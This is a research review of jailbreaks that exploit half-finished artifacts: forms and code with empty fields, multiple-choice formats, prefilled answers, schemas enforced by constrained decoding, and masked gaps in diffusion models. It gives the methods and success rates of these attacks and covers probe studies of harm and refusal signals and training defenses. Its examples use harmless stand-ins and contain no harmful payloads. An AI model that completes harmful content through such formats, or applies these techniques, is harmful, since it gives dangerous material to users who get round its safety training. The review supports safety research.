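Wu and colleagues' own method also relies on unfinished code, but it worked far more often. They gave models small programming projects that included a data file with some empty fields. The program rejected the file until the fields held suitable data, which for some tasks, such as testing a filter for harmful text, meant harmful text. Given the whole project in a single prompt, the same four models produced the most harmful grade of output in 88% to 97% of cases.

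The effect of a blank is hard to isolate because recent models treat it as an instruction, so removing the blank also removes part of the request. In a harmless test, the researchers gave several models a program containing a list of names with question marks in place of some entries. An older chatbot asked what it should do. A newer one filled in the missing names, and the same model with terminal access ran the program, read the error and kept going until the program worked.

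Another of their experiments kept the empty fields and varied how well harmful data suited the task. GPT-5.2 failed in 97% of cases when the project tested a real safety filter, 43% when it used an invented software library, and 23% when the task had no need for harmful text. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 98%, 94% and 73%. Even if the empty fields caused every GPT-5.2 failure in the task that didn't need harmful text, they would explain less than a quarter of its failures in the safety filter task, so most of those failures depended on the apparent purpose of the work.

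Wu and colleagues also took 100 projects in which the attack had worked and asked the model directly for the same data. It refused 74 times. The direct requests left out the program and its error messages as well as the empty fields, so this test can't show whether the empty fields themselves made the difference. All 100 cases were also ones where the attack had already succeeded, and some would probably have failed on a second try even with the form. *SafeRedirect* (2026), which proposes a defense against these attacks, attributes them to a drive to complete the task. This is close to the coherence view, but neither study compares a form with gaps to the same form without them.

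Weaker models were more likely to fill the field with harmful text when they saw a completed example. Qwen2.5 14B did so in 22% of cases without an example and in 96% with one. GPT-5.2 did so in 90% of cases either way. The example may have shown Qwen2.5 14B how to do the task, or given it harmful text to imitate.

A multiple-choice question is a form with a single field. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options. They put them to 14 models in seven formats, from an open question to a forced choice with further demands. In English, the share of answers with concrete harmful detail rose from 5% for the open question to 51.7% when the model had to choose an option and explain why. In Chinese, it rose from 4.7% to 53.4%.

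The options supplied harmful ideas and the prompt told the model to choose one, so again the blank wasn't the only difference. When the prompt also asked for a concrete procedure, the average success rate in Chinese fell by 21.4 percentage points, and the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 78% to 6%. The models still had an answer to fill in, so a pull towards completion can't be the whole explanation. The more explicit request may have made the harm easier to recognize.

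Chen and colleagues also found that adding an option to refuse, or a safety reminder, reduced compliance to nearly zero in several of the stronger models. So an empty field does not force these models to comply if they can fill it with a refusal.

Among studies of forms, *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) has the most carefully matched comparison. Models that use software tools receive descriptions of each tool and the fields it needs. The study combined harmful and harmless requests with the same descriptions, written either as a structured schema or as plain text, and measured an internal signal associated with refusal at the first token of the answer. The signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones clearly with plain text and more weakly with the schema. Since the content was the same, this supports the recognition view. However, the study tested the effect of format and did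 not compare filled fields with empty ones.

The evidence is thinner still for tables and diagrams. All 12 structures in *StructuralSleight* had blanks, and the flowchart attacks had no finished charts as a control. There appears to be no published test that varies only whether a table, form or diagram has a blank.

### An experiment that would isolate the gap

Such a test would need three versions of each request. In the recipe example, they would be:

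- a direct request for the amounts and method for step 3, with no table
- the same request below a finished table, in which the third row says "Beat in the eggs"
- the same request below the same table with the third row empty

All three versions contain the same request for information, in the same words. Neither table contains the requested details, so a full answer adds the same amount of information to each. The direct request has to name the step so that the finished row reveals no additional information.

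The opening also has to be the same. On open-weight models, the researchers could run every version twice, once with the model writing its own opening and once with a complete, neutral sentence already in place. Invented success rates for the harmful requests show how this would separate the three views:

| View and opening | Direct request | Finished table | Table with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, either opening | 5% | 5% | 40% |
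| First words, model's own opening | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| First words, fixed opening | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Recognition, either opening | 5% | 40% | 40% |

The finished table distinguishes the recognition view from the other two views, and the fixed opening distinguishes between those two. The opening has to be a complete sentence so that it ends at a natural break.

Each harmful request also needs a harmless twin, since a gap may simply make the task clearer. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model answers in full and B the share of harmless ones, the effect of the gap on safety is

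(H_gap − H_finished) − (B_gap − B_finished).

If the gap raises compliance from 30% to 45% on harmful requests and from 90% to 95% on harmless ones, the effect is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. The harmless twins should sound sensitive enough that models refuse some of them, as with Tan and colleagues' harmless goals. Otherwise, B would have no room to rise.

With 200 requests of each kind and one answer to each version, the margin of error in this example is about 11 points if the answers are independent, so an effect of 10 points would be easy to miss. With 800 requests of each kind, the margin falls to about 5 points.

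The comparison also needs to control for how the judges respond to format, because a completed table looks different from a paragraph, and style can change a verdict even when the harmful text stays the same. *Style Over Substance* (2026) placed a short refusal in front of unchanged harmful answers, and GPT-4o mini reversed 19.9% of its correct verdicts, while Claude reversed 0.4%. Researchers could put the content of every answer into the same layout before scoring it. They would also need human labels for a sample from each version, so that they could report the judges' error rates for each version, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend for any comparison of attacks.

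## Whether the model recognizes the harm as it fills the gap

A model that completes a harmful form may have failed to recognize the harm, as the recognition view predicts, or may have recognized it and continued anyway. The finished form looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to tell which happened.

The remedy depends on whether the model recognizes the harm. If it doesn't recognize harm in forms, developers can add harmful forms to its safety training or run a separate filter over the finished text. If it does, they can train it to act on its internal signal of harm, or use software that monitors the signal and stops the answer. Suppose a model completes 100 harmful forms. If the signal is high for 80 of them, a monitor could stop those 80 answers. If it is high for only 10, a monitor would miss the other 90, and training the model to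 act on the signal would also do little to prevent them.

### Probes, directions and interventions

At each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. Suppose the list has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so only the first average differs.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on lists of a model's activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. If the weights are 2 and 0 and the constant is −4, a request with activations (2.5, 4) gets a total of 1, which the logistic formula converts into a 73% probability of harm.

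A direction is the difference between two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

v = (mean_harmful − mean_harmless) / ‖mean_harmful − mean_harmless‖.

Here the difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0), and the same request scores 2.5 along it. That is closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

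Probes and directions show that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. An intervention tests this by changing the activations and observing the output. Removing the direction from (2.5, 4) leaves (0, 4), and adding twice the direction gives (4.5, 4). The direction affects refusal if removing it makes the model answer a request that it used to refuse, or if adding it makes the model refuse to explain something harmless, such as how to bake a cake.

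### Harm and refusal as separate signals

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues used this method to compare harmful and harmless requests at the chat template's markers just before the answer. Removing the resulting direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Other researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harm.

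*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's markers. When the model wrongly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, the activations at the first position grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the second grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The directions at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

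Adding either direction could make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell them apart. They asked models whether a request, such as one to make a cake, could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Models normally answered "No" for the cake. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally didn't change it. They concluded that the harm direction changes how the model judges a request, and that the refusal direction mostly triggers the wording of a refusal.

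The result for the harm direction is convincing, but the result for the refusal direction is less so, because "No" is also a natural word for refusing, and pushing the model towards that word could hide a change in its judgment. In reply to a reader's question, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that they had counted "No" answers as refusals in this test. They added that the refusal direction may elicit refusal words without a decision to decline.

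They also found that models refused far less often when the prompt left out the markers after the request. This may explain why Llama 3.1 8B gave more harmful answers without a chat template in Kim and colleagues' tests of unfinished questions, since removing the template also removes the tokens at which refusal usually forms. But Qwen3 4B gave fewer harmful answers without the template in those tests, so the explanation does not fit every model.

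More recent work supports the separation but complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from Olmo 3 7B. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on moral judgments barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). The study then swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. Refusal responded to little more than a single harm signal, while moral judgments responded to a wide range of moral content. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal responded to broader moral content. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 refusal directions and found that the most common type of refusal depended on the direction used.

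### Prefilled answers

A prefill comes after the user's message, so it can't change the activations the model computed while reading that message. To test whether the model registered harm at that stage, Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a probe on the last token of the prompt.

Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 100% of harmful requests without a prefill, but only 3% when its response was prefilled with a short agreement to help. On the harmful requests the model then answered, the probe's average harm score was 0.975, compared with 0.055 on harmless requests. Three other small models gave similar results. In Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, refusals fell from 100% to 15%, and the average harm score on the answered requests was 0.96. A failure to notice the harm in a request therefore can't explain why prefilling works on these models.

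Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), scored only 0.21 on average, so the probe was not simply detecting alarming words. But harmful requests phrased differently from the training examples scored only 0.49, so a monitor built on this probe would miss many of them.

Kwon also added the harm direction during the answer, to the activations of the prefill and the tokens after it. This raised refusals to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. In a test of position, adding the direction to only the first half of these tokens produced refusals in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it to all of them (41%). Adding it to only the second half produced refusals in 6% of cases, even at double strength. This fits the first-words view, although the first half included about seven tokens beyond the prefill.

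Another experiment blocked attention from the early tokens of the answer to the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect. In the pretrained version of the model, which had no refusal training to disable, blocking attention to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. The prefill therefore seems to work mainly through ordinary text continuation, as both the coherence view and the first-words view predict.

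### Recognition during the answer

A model that recognizes harm in a request may not recognize it in its own half-written answer. Kwon measured the harm signal at the start of the answer and found that it was 2.80 without a prefill and 0.22 with one. But a harmless opening introducing a fun fact lowered it further, to −0.82. The measurement mostly reflected the words at that position, so it is hard to use as evidence of what the model had recognized.

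Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, calculated separate harm and refusal directions for the prompt and for the first 32 tokens of the answer. They applied them to successful attacks of three kinds on Llama 3.1 8B, and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B:

| Attack | Harm signal in prompt | Refusal signal in prompt | Both signals in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona that ignores the rules | High | Low | High |
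| Rewritten request | Low | High | High |
| Code with a list to fill | Low | Low | Moderate |

The last row is Ren and colleagues' CodeAttack, the only one of the three attacks that uses a half-finished artifact. Before the model answered, its activations were close to those for harmless prompts, so it seems to have missed the harm. The harm signals in the activations rose as it wrote, but less than for the other attacks. CodeAttack usually disguises the request as well as leaving a gap, and the disguise alone could explain the low signals in the prompt.

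Chua and colleagues conclude that models recognize harmful content while they write it, even when they missed it in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku's late recognition of the word "bomb" is similar. However, Chua and colleagues derived the harm direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so harmful text would score high along it even if the model had only represented the topic and not identified the text as something to refuse. The row for rewritten requests also shows that a high refusal signal before the answer doesn't guarantee a refusal.

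The remedy trains the model so that both signals rise together on harmful requests and answers. It cut the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of its original level on both models. We would expect this if the models had recognized harm without acting on it, but the training also included ordinary example refusals, which could have produced part of the improvement.

*Involuntary Jailbreak* (Guo, Li and Kankanhalli, 2025) used a prompt that led models to write harmful questions and answers and to label which questions should be refused. Most of the leading models of August 2025 gave at least one harmful answer in more than 90 of 100 attempts. For Grok 4, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5, the number of answers a judge model found unsafe closely matched the number of questions the models themselves had labelled unsafe.

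These models could evidently tell which questions they would normally refuse, and they answered them anyway. But the prompt included instructions to produce such questions and label them in a specified way. The labels therefore show that the models could follow those instructions correctly, but they are weaker evidence that the models assessed each answer as they wrote it.

### Prompts that end in an empty field

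*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) tested 24 kinds of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on Vicuna 13B, an early open-weight chat model. One jailbreak asked for a Wikipedia article on the harmful topic and ended with an empty field for the title. It succeeded 67% of the time, while the same prompt without the field succeeded less than 20% of the time, so the empty field made this model much more likely to comply. It may have worked by getting the model to begin with a title, where a refusal would normally go.

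Ball and colleagues measured the harm signal at the end of the prompt. Most of the successful attacks lowered it substantially, which suggests that the model did not recognize the harm. But in some successful examples of two attacks, the article with the empty field and one that required an answer in JSON, the signal remained much higher than for the other effective attacks.

One suggested explanation is that the model may have recognized the harm but never learned to refuse in JSON. Another is that its training to follow instructions may have outweighed the signal of harm. The JSON explanation suggests revising the recognition view, since a model may detect harm in a format but not have learned from safety training how to refuse in it.

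The expanded study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), covers seven models. On average, every kind of attack lowered the harm signal in Vicuna 13B, so the two exceptions differed only in degree. The size of the drop did not clearly predict how often an attack worked. The measurement may also mix harm with refusal, because it was taken at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. When Ball and colleagues used a harm direction averaged over the whole request, the drops were smaller in every model but one.

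In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues tested seven attack methods on five models and found that successful attacks generally moved the activations of harmful prompts closer to those of safe ones. This is further evidence that models can miss the harm. Such a shift is possible only when an attack changes the prompt, so the finding doesn't conflict with Kwon's results for prefills.

### Whether jailbreaks share a mechanism

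If every attack worked by hiding harm from the model, one remedy might stop them all. Ball and colleagues tested this by calculating how each attack changed a model's activations and subtracting that change while the model answered other attacks. On Vicuna 13B, only about 2% of previously successful attacks still worked, compared with 66% after subtracting a random direction. When they left the harm component out of the subtraction, 48% still worked, so lowering the harm signal seems to be a large part of what these attacks have in common. On MPT 7B, leaving it out made little difference, raising the share of attacks that still worked from 5% to 7%.

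*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) concludes instead that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt. The researchers studied 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods, and trained probes on five models to predict from a model's activations on the prompt whether an attack would succeed. The probes worked well on familiar attacks but poorly on kinds left out of the training data. In earlier tests on Gemma 7B, a linear probe was 93% accurate on familiar attacks and 64% accurate on new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

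Both findings can be true because Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without an attack, while Kirch and colleagues compared attacks that worked with attacks that failed. Many attacks may lower the same harm signal, and other features may determine which ones succeed.

Two attacks in both studies are especially relevant to half-finished artifacts. The article with an empty title field was the most effective attack on Gemma 7B in Kirch and colleagues' main study, at 35%. Prefix injection, which asks the model to write a compliant opening, was the most effective on Qwen2.5 7B, at over 60%. Both studies also include JSON attacks, but these impose a format or supply examples rather than leaving a field open. Neither study includes a true prefill, since both examine prompts.

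### Which formats hide the harm

The internal evidence covers only some of the formats in which models complete harmful text:

| Format | Signal before the answer | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | Harm signal high | Recognized harm without refusal |
| Article with an empty title field | Harm signal lowered, sometimes only slightly | Mixed, on older models |
| Answer required in JSON | Harm signal lowered, sometimes only slightly | Mixed, on older models |
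| Code with a list to fill and a disguised request | Harm and refusal signals low | Missed harm, at least at first |
| Tool descriptions written as a schema | Refusal signal weakened | Unclear, since harm had no separate measurement |
| Tables, forms and flowcharts with visible harmful words | No published measurement found | Unknown |

Reasoning models that write harmful reasoning and then refuse in the final answer may also have recognized the harm earlier, but the refusal doesn't show when.

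The three-version experiment, which compares a direct request, a finished table and a table with a gap, could test whether the model recognizes the harm as it fills the gap. On open-weight models, researchers could measure the internal harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. If both tables lowered the harm signal equally relative to the direct request, the table format would be hiding the harm. If only the table with the gap lowered it, the gap would be hiding the harm. If the harm signal stayed high in all three versions and the model still complied more often with the gap, it would have recognized the harm and filled the gap anyway.

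## When the output format cannot be left

A model that fills in a half-finished table in a chat window could have refused instead. Some software removes that choice. A recipe app, for example, might let the model write only a number and a unit for each ingredient. If the model then writes "250 g", the output doesn't show whether it was inclined to complete the recipe.

Suppose two models receive the same harmful form. When they can write freely, one fills it in 90% of the time and the other 1%. If software allows them to output only completed forms, both rates become 100%. A high completion rate under this constraint is therefore weak evidence that a model tends to finish documents that have been started.

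The multiple-choice questions that Chen and colleagues tested are an intermediate case. No software forced a model to choose an answer, so it could still refuse by ignoring the instruction to pick one. Several stronger models almost stopped complying when one of the options was to refuse, so much of their compliance seems to have come from having no way to refuse within the format. For example, Qwen3-Max's attack success rate in English fell from 66% to 1%.

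Llama 3.1 8B's compliance, by contrast, fell only from 70% to 64.7% when it had a refusal option. It chose that option 2% of the time and refused outside the listed options 33.3% of the time. Software that accepted only the listed options would have made the refusals outside them impossible.

### How software enforces a format

Constrained decoding relies on a grammar, a set of rules that define which outputs are valid. Developers often supply the rules as a schema, which lists the fields an output must contain and the type of value each one takes. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the procedure, which repeats for every token:

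1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
2. The software checks which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token from them.

In symbols, the new probability of a token v is

P′(v) = m(v) · P(v) / Σ_u m(u) · P(u),

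where m is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one.

Suppose that after a harmful request, a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a token that opens a refusal, 0.04 to an opening brace and 0.01 to everything else. A JSON object has to start with a brace, so the software allows nothing else, and the brace's probability becomes 0.04 / 0.04 = 1.00. The result would be the same if the brace's original probability were 0.0001. If the software also allowed the refusal token, the model would generate it 0.95 / 0.99 ≈ 96% of the time, which is the reason for adding a refusal field to structured outputs.

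A brace is harmless, and whether the model can refuse after it depends on the fields. The model can't refuse in a field that accepts only a whole number, but in a free-text field it can write that it won't help. It can't stop there, because the software also blocks the token that ends the answer until the structure is complete.

Asking for a format and enforcing it can have different effects, even on harmless tasks. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, about 4.4 for GPT-OSS-20B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Enforcement can therefore change the content of an answer as well as its layout, so a study of forced formats needs a control that only requests the same format. Commercial models add a complication because vendors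 differ in how strictly they enforce a schema, as *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) points out.

### Schemas turned against refusal

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, showed that people who can supply a schema can use it to get past a model's refusals. They released the study in March 2025 and later added newer models, bringing the total to 13.

Their simpler attack put harmful text in the schema and left the prompt harmless. The software forced the model to write that text, and the model then continued freely. On average, this succeeded on 95.8% of requests across five test sets with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one set, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.2% of requests without the attack and 100% with it. A filter that checked the schema cut the average success rate to 7.9%, because the harmful text was visible there.

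A second attack disguised the request so that neither the prompt nor the schema looked harmful by itself. Its average success rate was 94.3% on GPT-5, 94.7% on GPT-OSS-120B, 97.5% on DeepSeek-R1 and 99.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still succeeded on 75.8% of requests to GPT-4o when a filter checked the prompt and schema together.

The judge model counted an answer only if it contained specific, usable harmful content, so the forced text alone was not enough to count. The forced text acted much like a prefill, and let users put words into the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which don't accept prefills. Forced text can also influence harmless answers. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that scores on school mathematics problems depended on where an instruction appeared, including whether it was in the names of the schema's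 fields.

Two further experiments give some idea of how far the models cooperated once they could write freely. In the first, Zhang and colleagues examined token probabilities in Phi-3.5-MoE, an open-weight model that refused the plain request almost every time. A JSON format alone roughly halved the probability of a refusal. When the researchers also forced the harmful opening, direct refusals disappeared, but other safe continuations remained highly probable. Harmful continuations became the most likely only after the researchers added further instructions.

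The other experiment compared the ordinary Llama 3 8B with a version retrained to disrupt the internal activity associated with harmful text. On 50 requests, the simpler attack succeeded 84% of the time on the ordinary model and 32% on the retrained one. The schema forced the same text on both, so the difference must come from what the models wrote freely. When the researchers combined the schema with a jailbreak prompt, however, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests to the retrained model.

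The disguised attack worked only 24% of the time on the ordinary Llama 3 8B, apparently because the model struggled to decode the request. The recognition view predicts this pattern for an obscure format and a weaker model. The result also makes the high rates on GPT-5 and the other large models hard to interpret, since those attacks combined a disguised request with an enforced format. A clearer test would give the same disguised requests to models that were free to abandon the format.

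### Filling gaps in any order

In a masked diffusion language model, the text around a gap can restrict the answer even when no grammar constrains the output. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) explain in *A2D* that training software masks a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to predict them from the tokens that remain on both sides. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of masked positions. At each step it predicts all of them, and the software keeps some of the predictions, often the most confident ones, and leaves the other positions masked until a later step.

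The same procedure can fill gaps in an existing text. A recipe, for example, might have an empty third step followed by "whisk the mixture until smooth". An ordinary language model would fill the step using only the text before it. A diffusion model also uses the whisking instruction, and the software keeps that instruction unchanged whatever the model writes.

Bayes' rule shows why this makes a refusal unlikely. The probability of a refusal in the gap is proportional to

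P(refusal | text before) · P(text after | refusal, text before).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model must fill a gap in a harmful document. Based only on the text before the gap, a refusal has a probability of 0.9 and a harmful instruction 0.1. The fixed text after the gap would follow a refusal with probability 0.001 and an instruction with probability 0.2. Multiplying these gives 0.0009 for a refusal and 0.02 for an instruction, so the probability of a refusal falls from 90% to about 4% (0.0009/0.0209). The gap may also be too short for a refusal.

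Even so, a refusal remains possible, whereas a grammar can rule it out. Safety training designed for diffusion models can make use of this possibility. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of such attacks from over 80% to near zero.

Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Behind the Mask*, first reported the weakness in July 2025. They left each harmful request readable and followed it with fixed, harmless text that had gaps in it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, they also tested the parts separately with LLaDA 8B, an open-weight diffusion model:

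| What the model received | Judged harmful |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 17.7% |
| Request and one block of masked positions | 16.8% |
| Request and fixed text without gaps | 14.0% |
| Request and fixed text with gaps | 55.5% |

The masked positions and the fixed text raised the rate only when used together. But the version without masked positions also let the model write its own reply, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Generic connecting words reached 54.8%, almost as high as text tailored to each request. Since generic words give the model no harmful examples to copy, imitation can't explain much of the increase.

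Dividing the 50 masked positions into several gaps also raised the attack's success rate. The attack succeeded 31.5% of the time with one gap, 48.5% with two and 55.5% with three. With ten gaps the rate fell to 43.5%, probably because five tokens per gap are often too few for a useful instruction.

Dream 7B, another open-weight diffusion model, had refused plain requests more reliably than LLaDA. Its rate rose from 0% to 57.5% on HarmBench and from 0% to 90% on a second set, JailbreakBench.

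The rates depend heavily on how they are measured. LLaDA's rate would be 96.3% if every answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but that overstates the harm when the gaps leave little room for such phrases. Jeung and colleagues tested the same attack and model on HarmBench requests and reported 82.9%, compared with Wen and colleagues' 55.5%.

The attacker needs control over the masked positions in the model's answer, and a company can withhold that control, as it can with prefills. Developers can now also enforce grammars on diffusion models. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) describes one method and warns that people could misuse it to produce valid but malicious commands for software tools.

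### Requested templates and fixed text

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, provide the closest comparison between inclination and force. They put harmful requests into unfinished code, tables, text and data formats, and asked diffusion models to complete them. The models wrote the whole answer themselves and could refuse. The researchers set the results beside those for Wen and colleagues' attack, in which the text around the gaps is fixed:

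| Model and test set | Plain request | Template requested | Text held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, JailbreakBench | 15% | 86% | 81% |
| LLaDA, HarmBench | 22% | 78% | 55% |
| Dream, JailbreakBench | 0% | 33% | 90% |
| Dream, HarmBench | 1% | 14% | 58% |

LLaDA completed the templates at least as often when it was free to refuse as when the surrounding text was fixed, so the fixed text is not needed to explain its behaviour. Dream mostly resisted when the templates were only requested, but complied when the surrounding text was fixed. A study that tested only fixed text would have made the two models look about equally inclined to complete harmful documents.

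The comparison is approximate because the templates differ and the rates for fixed text match those Wen and colleagues had published. The two studies probably also used different settings, since LLaDA's rate for plain requests on JailbreakBench was 15% in one and 0% in the other. Both studies found 0% for Dream, and the gap between its last two columns is probably too large for such differences to explain.

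He and colleagues also found that diffusion models often correct themselves. Under an older attack, LLaDA 1.5 tended to predict compliant words in the early steps and then replace them with a refusal. Templates largely prevented this. The researchers also tested an existing attack that rewords a request and puts it in a template. LLaDA gave harmful answers 63% of the time with the template and 9% with the rewording alone. The researchers could reach Google's Gemini Diffusion only through ordinary prompts, but it still gave unsafe output for five of ten templates. Withholding control over masked positions therefore doesn't remove the problem.

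### Early steps and first words

In ordinary models, the first words of an answer are also the first that the model writes. Diffusion models separate the two, which makes a new test of the first-words view possible. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, fixed a short compliant phrase at different points in a 128-token answer before the model wrote anything else:

| Position of the phrase | LLaDA | Dream |
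|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Start of the answer | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| One eighth of the way through | 71.9% | 31.6% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 29.7% | 5.1% |

The phrase had by far the most effect at the start, as the first-words view predicts. But LLaDA still gave harmful answers nearly 30% of the time when the phrase came three quarters of the way through and the model could choose its own opening. In one printed answer, the model opens with a refusal and then complies after the phrase. The rate may be lower than at the start partly because a phrase that late leaves only about 30 tokens for harmful detail.

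For diffusion models, the first-words view therefore has to cover the first steps of writing as well as the first positions. Jeung and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of LLaDA with the base model and found that the predictions differed strongly in the first steps and much less later, whether the models filled positions from left to right, by confidence or at random.

The recognition view has less support. Wen and colleagues left the harmful requests readable, and Dream refused nearly all of them when they came without a template. Wang and colleagues tracked words associated with refusal as the models wrote. These words appeared among the predictions in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, but the software kept them in only 4.1% and 2.0%. In safe answers, it kept them at least 98% of the time. The models often seem to have started to refuse and then lost the refusal.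 But the test measured refusal words, not recognition of harm, so it can't rule out weak recognition. It also doesn't apply to disguised schemas, where a model may miss the harm at first.

Schemas provide little evidence for the coherence view, because the software produces the structure and the model can't abandon it. Fixed text around gaps is more informative, since the model chooses words to fit what comes both before and after. Jeung and colleagues removed only one sentence from a harmful text. Even after three other kinds of additional training, including training on refusals, Dream supplied harmful content more than 60% of the time. This is strong evidence that models fit their words to text they cannot change, but it doesn't show whether they would also finish a document they could abandon. On He and colleagues' templates, which the models could abandon, LLaDA usually finished the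 document, while Dream usually did not.

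## Training models to refuse partway through

The three views lead to different advice about training. On the coherence view, developers should teach models to stop in the middle of a sentence, a table row or a function. On the first-words view, they should train models on refusals that begin at many points in an answer, not only at the start. On the recognition view, they should add harmful tables, forms and code to the safety training data.

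In practice, the first two recommendations lead to almost the same training examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, so the success of these examples wouldn't show which of the two views is right. The recognition view alone implies that training on ordinary prose will do little to make models refuse partway through code or tables.

### Answers that begin harmfully and turn into refusals

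Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, also tried to make it affect later tokens. They built "safety recovery examples", in which the model sees a harmful request and the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and learns to continue with a refusal. For example, if pancakes were a forbidden subject, one example might read "Step 1: Sift the flour into I can't help with this recipe."

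Training minimizes

α · E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)],

where E is an average over examples and π is the probability the model gives to a text. The first term is small when the model makes the refusal likely after k tokens of harmful answer. Those k tokens serve only as context, so the model gets no reward for writing them. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the original model's own answers y′, to keep its ordinary behaviour the same. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. In half of the safety examples k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100.

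Suppose the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.1% after "Sift the flour into". That token adds −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9 to the loss. Once its probability has risen to 90%, it adds only about 0.1. Recovery examples therefore train the model most strongly at positions that ordinary refusal examples don't include.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 sets of request, harmful answer and refusal, together with harmless instructions. The attack success rates were:

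| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimized string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

General helpfulness fell slightly. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. That comparison used ordinary instructions, so it provides little evidence about over-refusal. The prefills were also no longer than 40 tokens, well within the training range, and none of the attacks used an unfamiliar format such as code or a table.

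*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer prefills. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of training refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the original model refused at most 1.3%. The training therefore still had some effect far beyond the 100 tokens in the original recipe. The researchers checked only the next 50 tokens for a refusal, so they would have missed any that came later.

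However, just 50 steps of further fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. The original training also gave Gemma little protection against prompts that disguise or reword the request. The average success rate of four attack methods fell only from 76.5% to 62.5% on Gemma, but from 47% to 12% on Llama 2.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues write that this training substantially increases over-refusal. They report an increase for Llama 2 but not for Gemma, whose trained version refused 12.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 14% for the original model.

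### A refusal at every position

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) starts from a similar observation. Across 800 requests from six kinds of attack, Llama 3 8B Instruct produced a refusal word within the first five tokens 478 times, and later than that only twice. The study's method, decoupled refusal training, adds a second part to the loss:

−log P(r | x, h_<k) − Σ_t log P("sorry" | x, h_<t).

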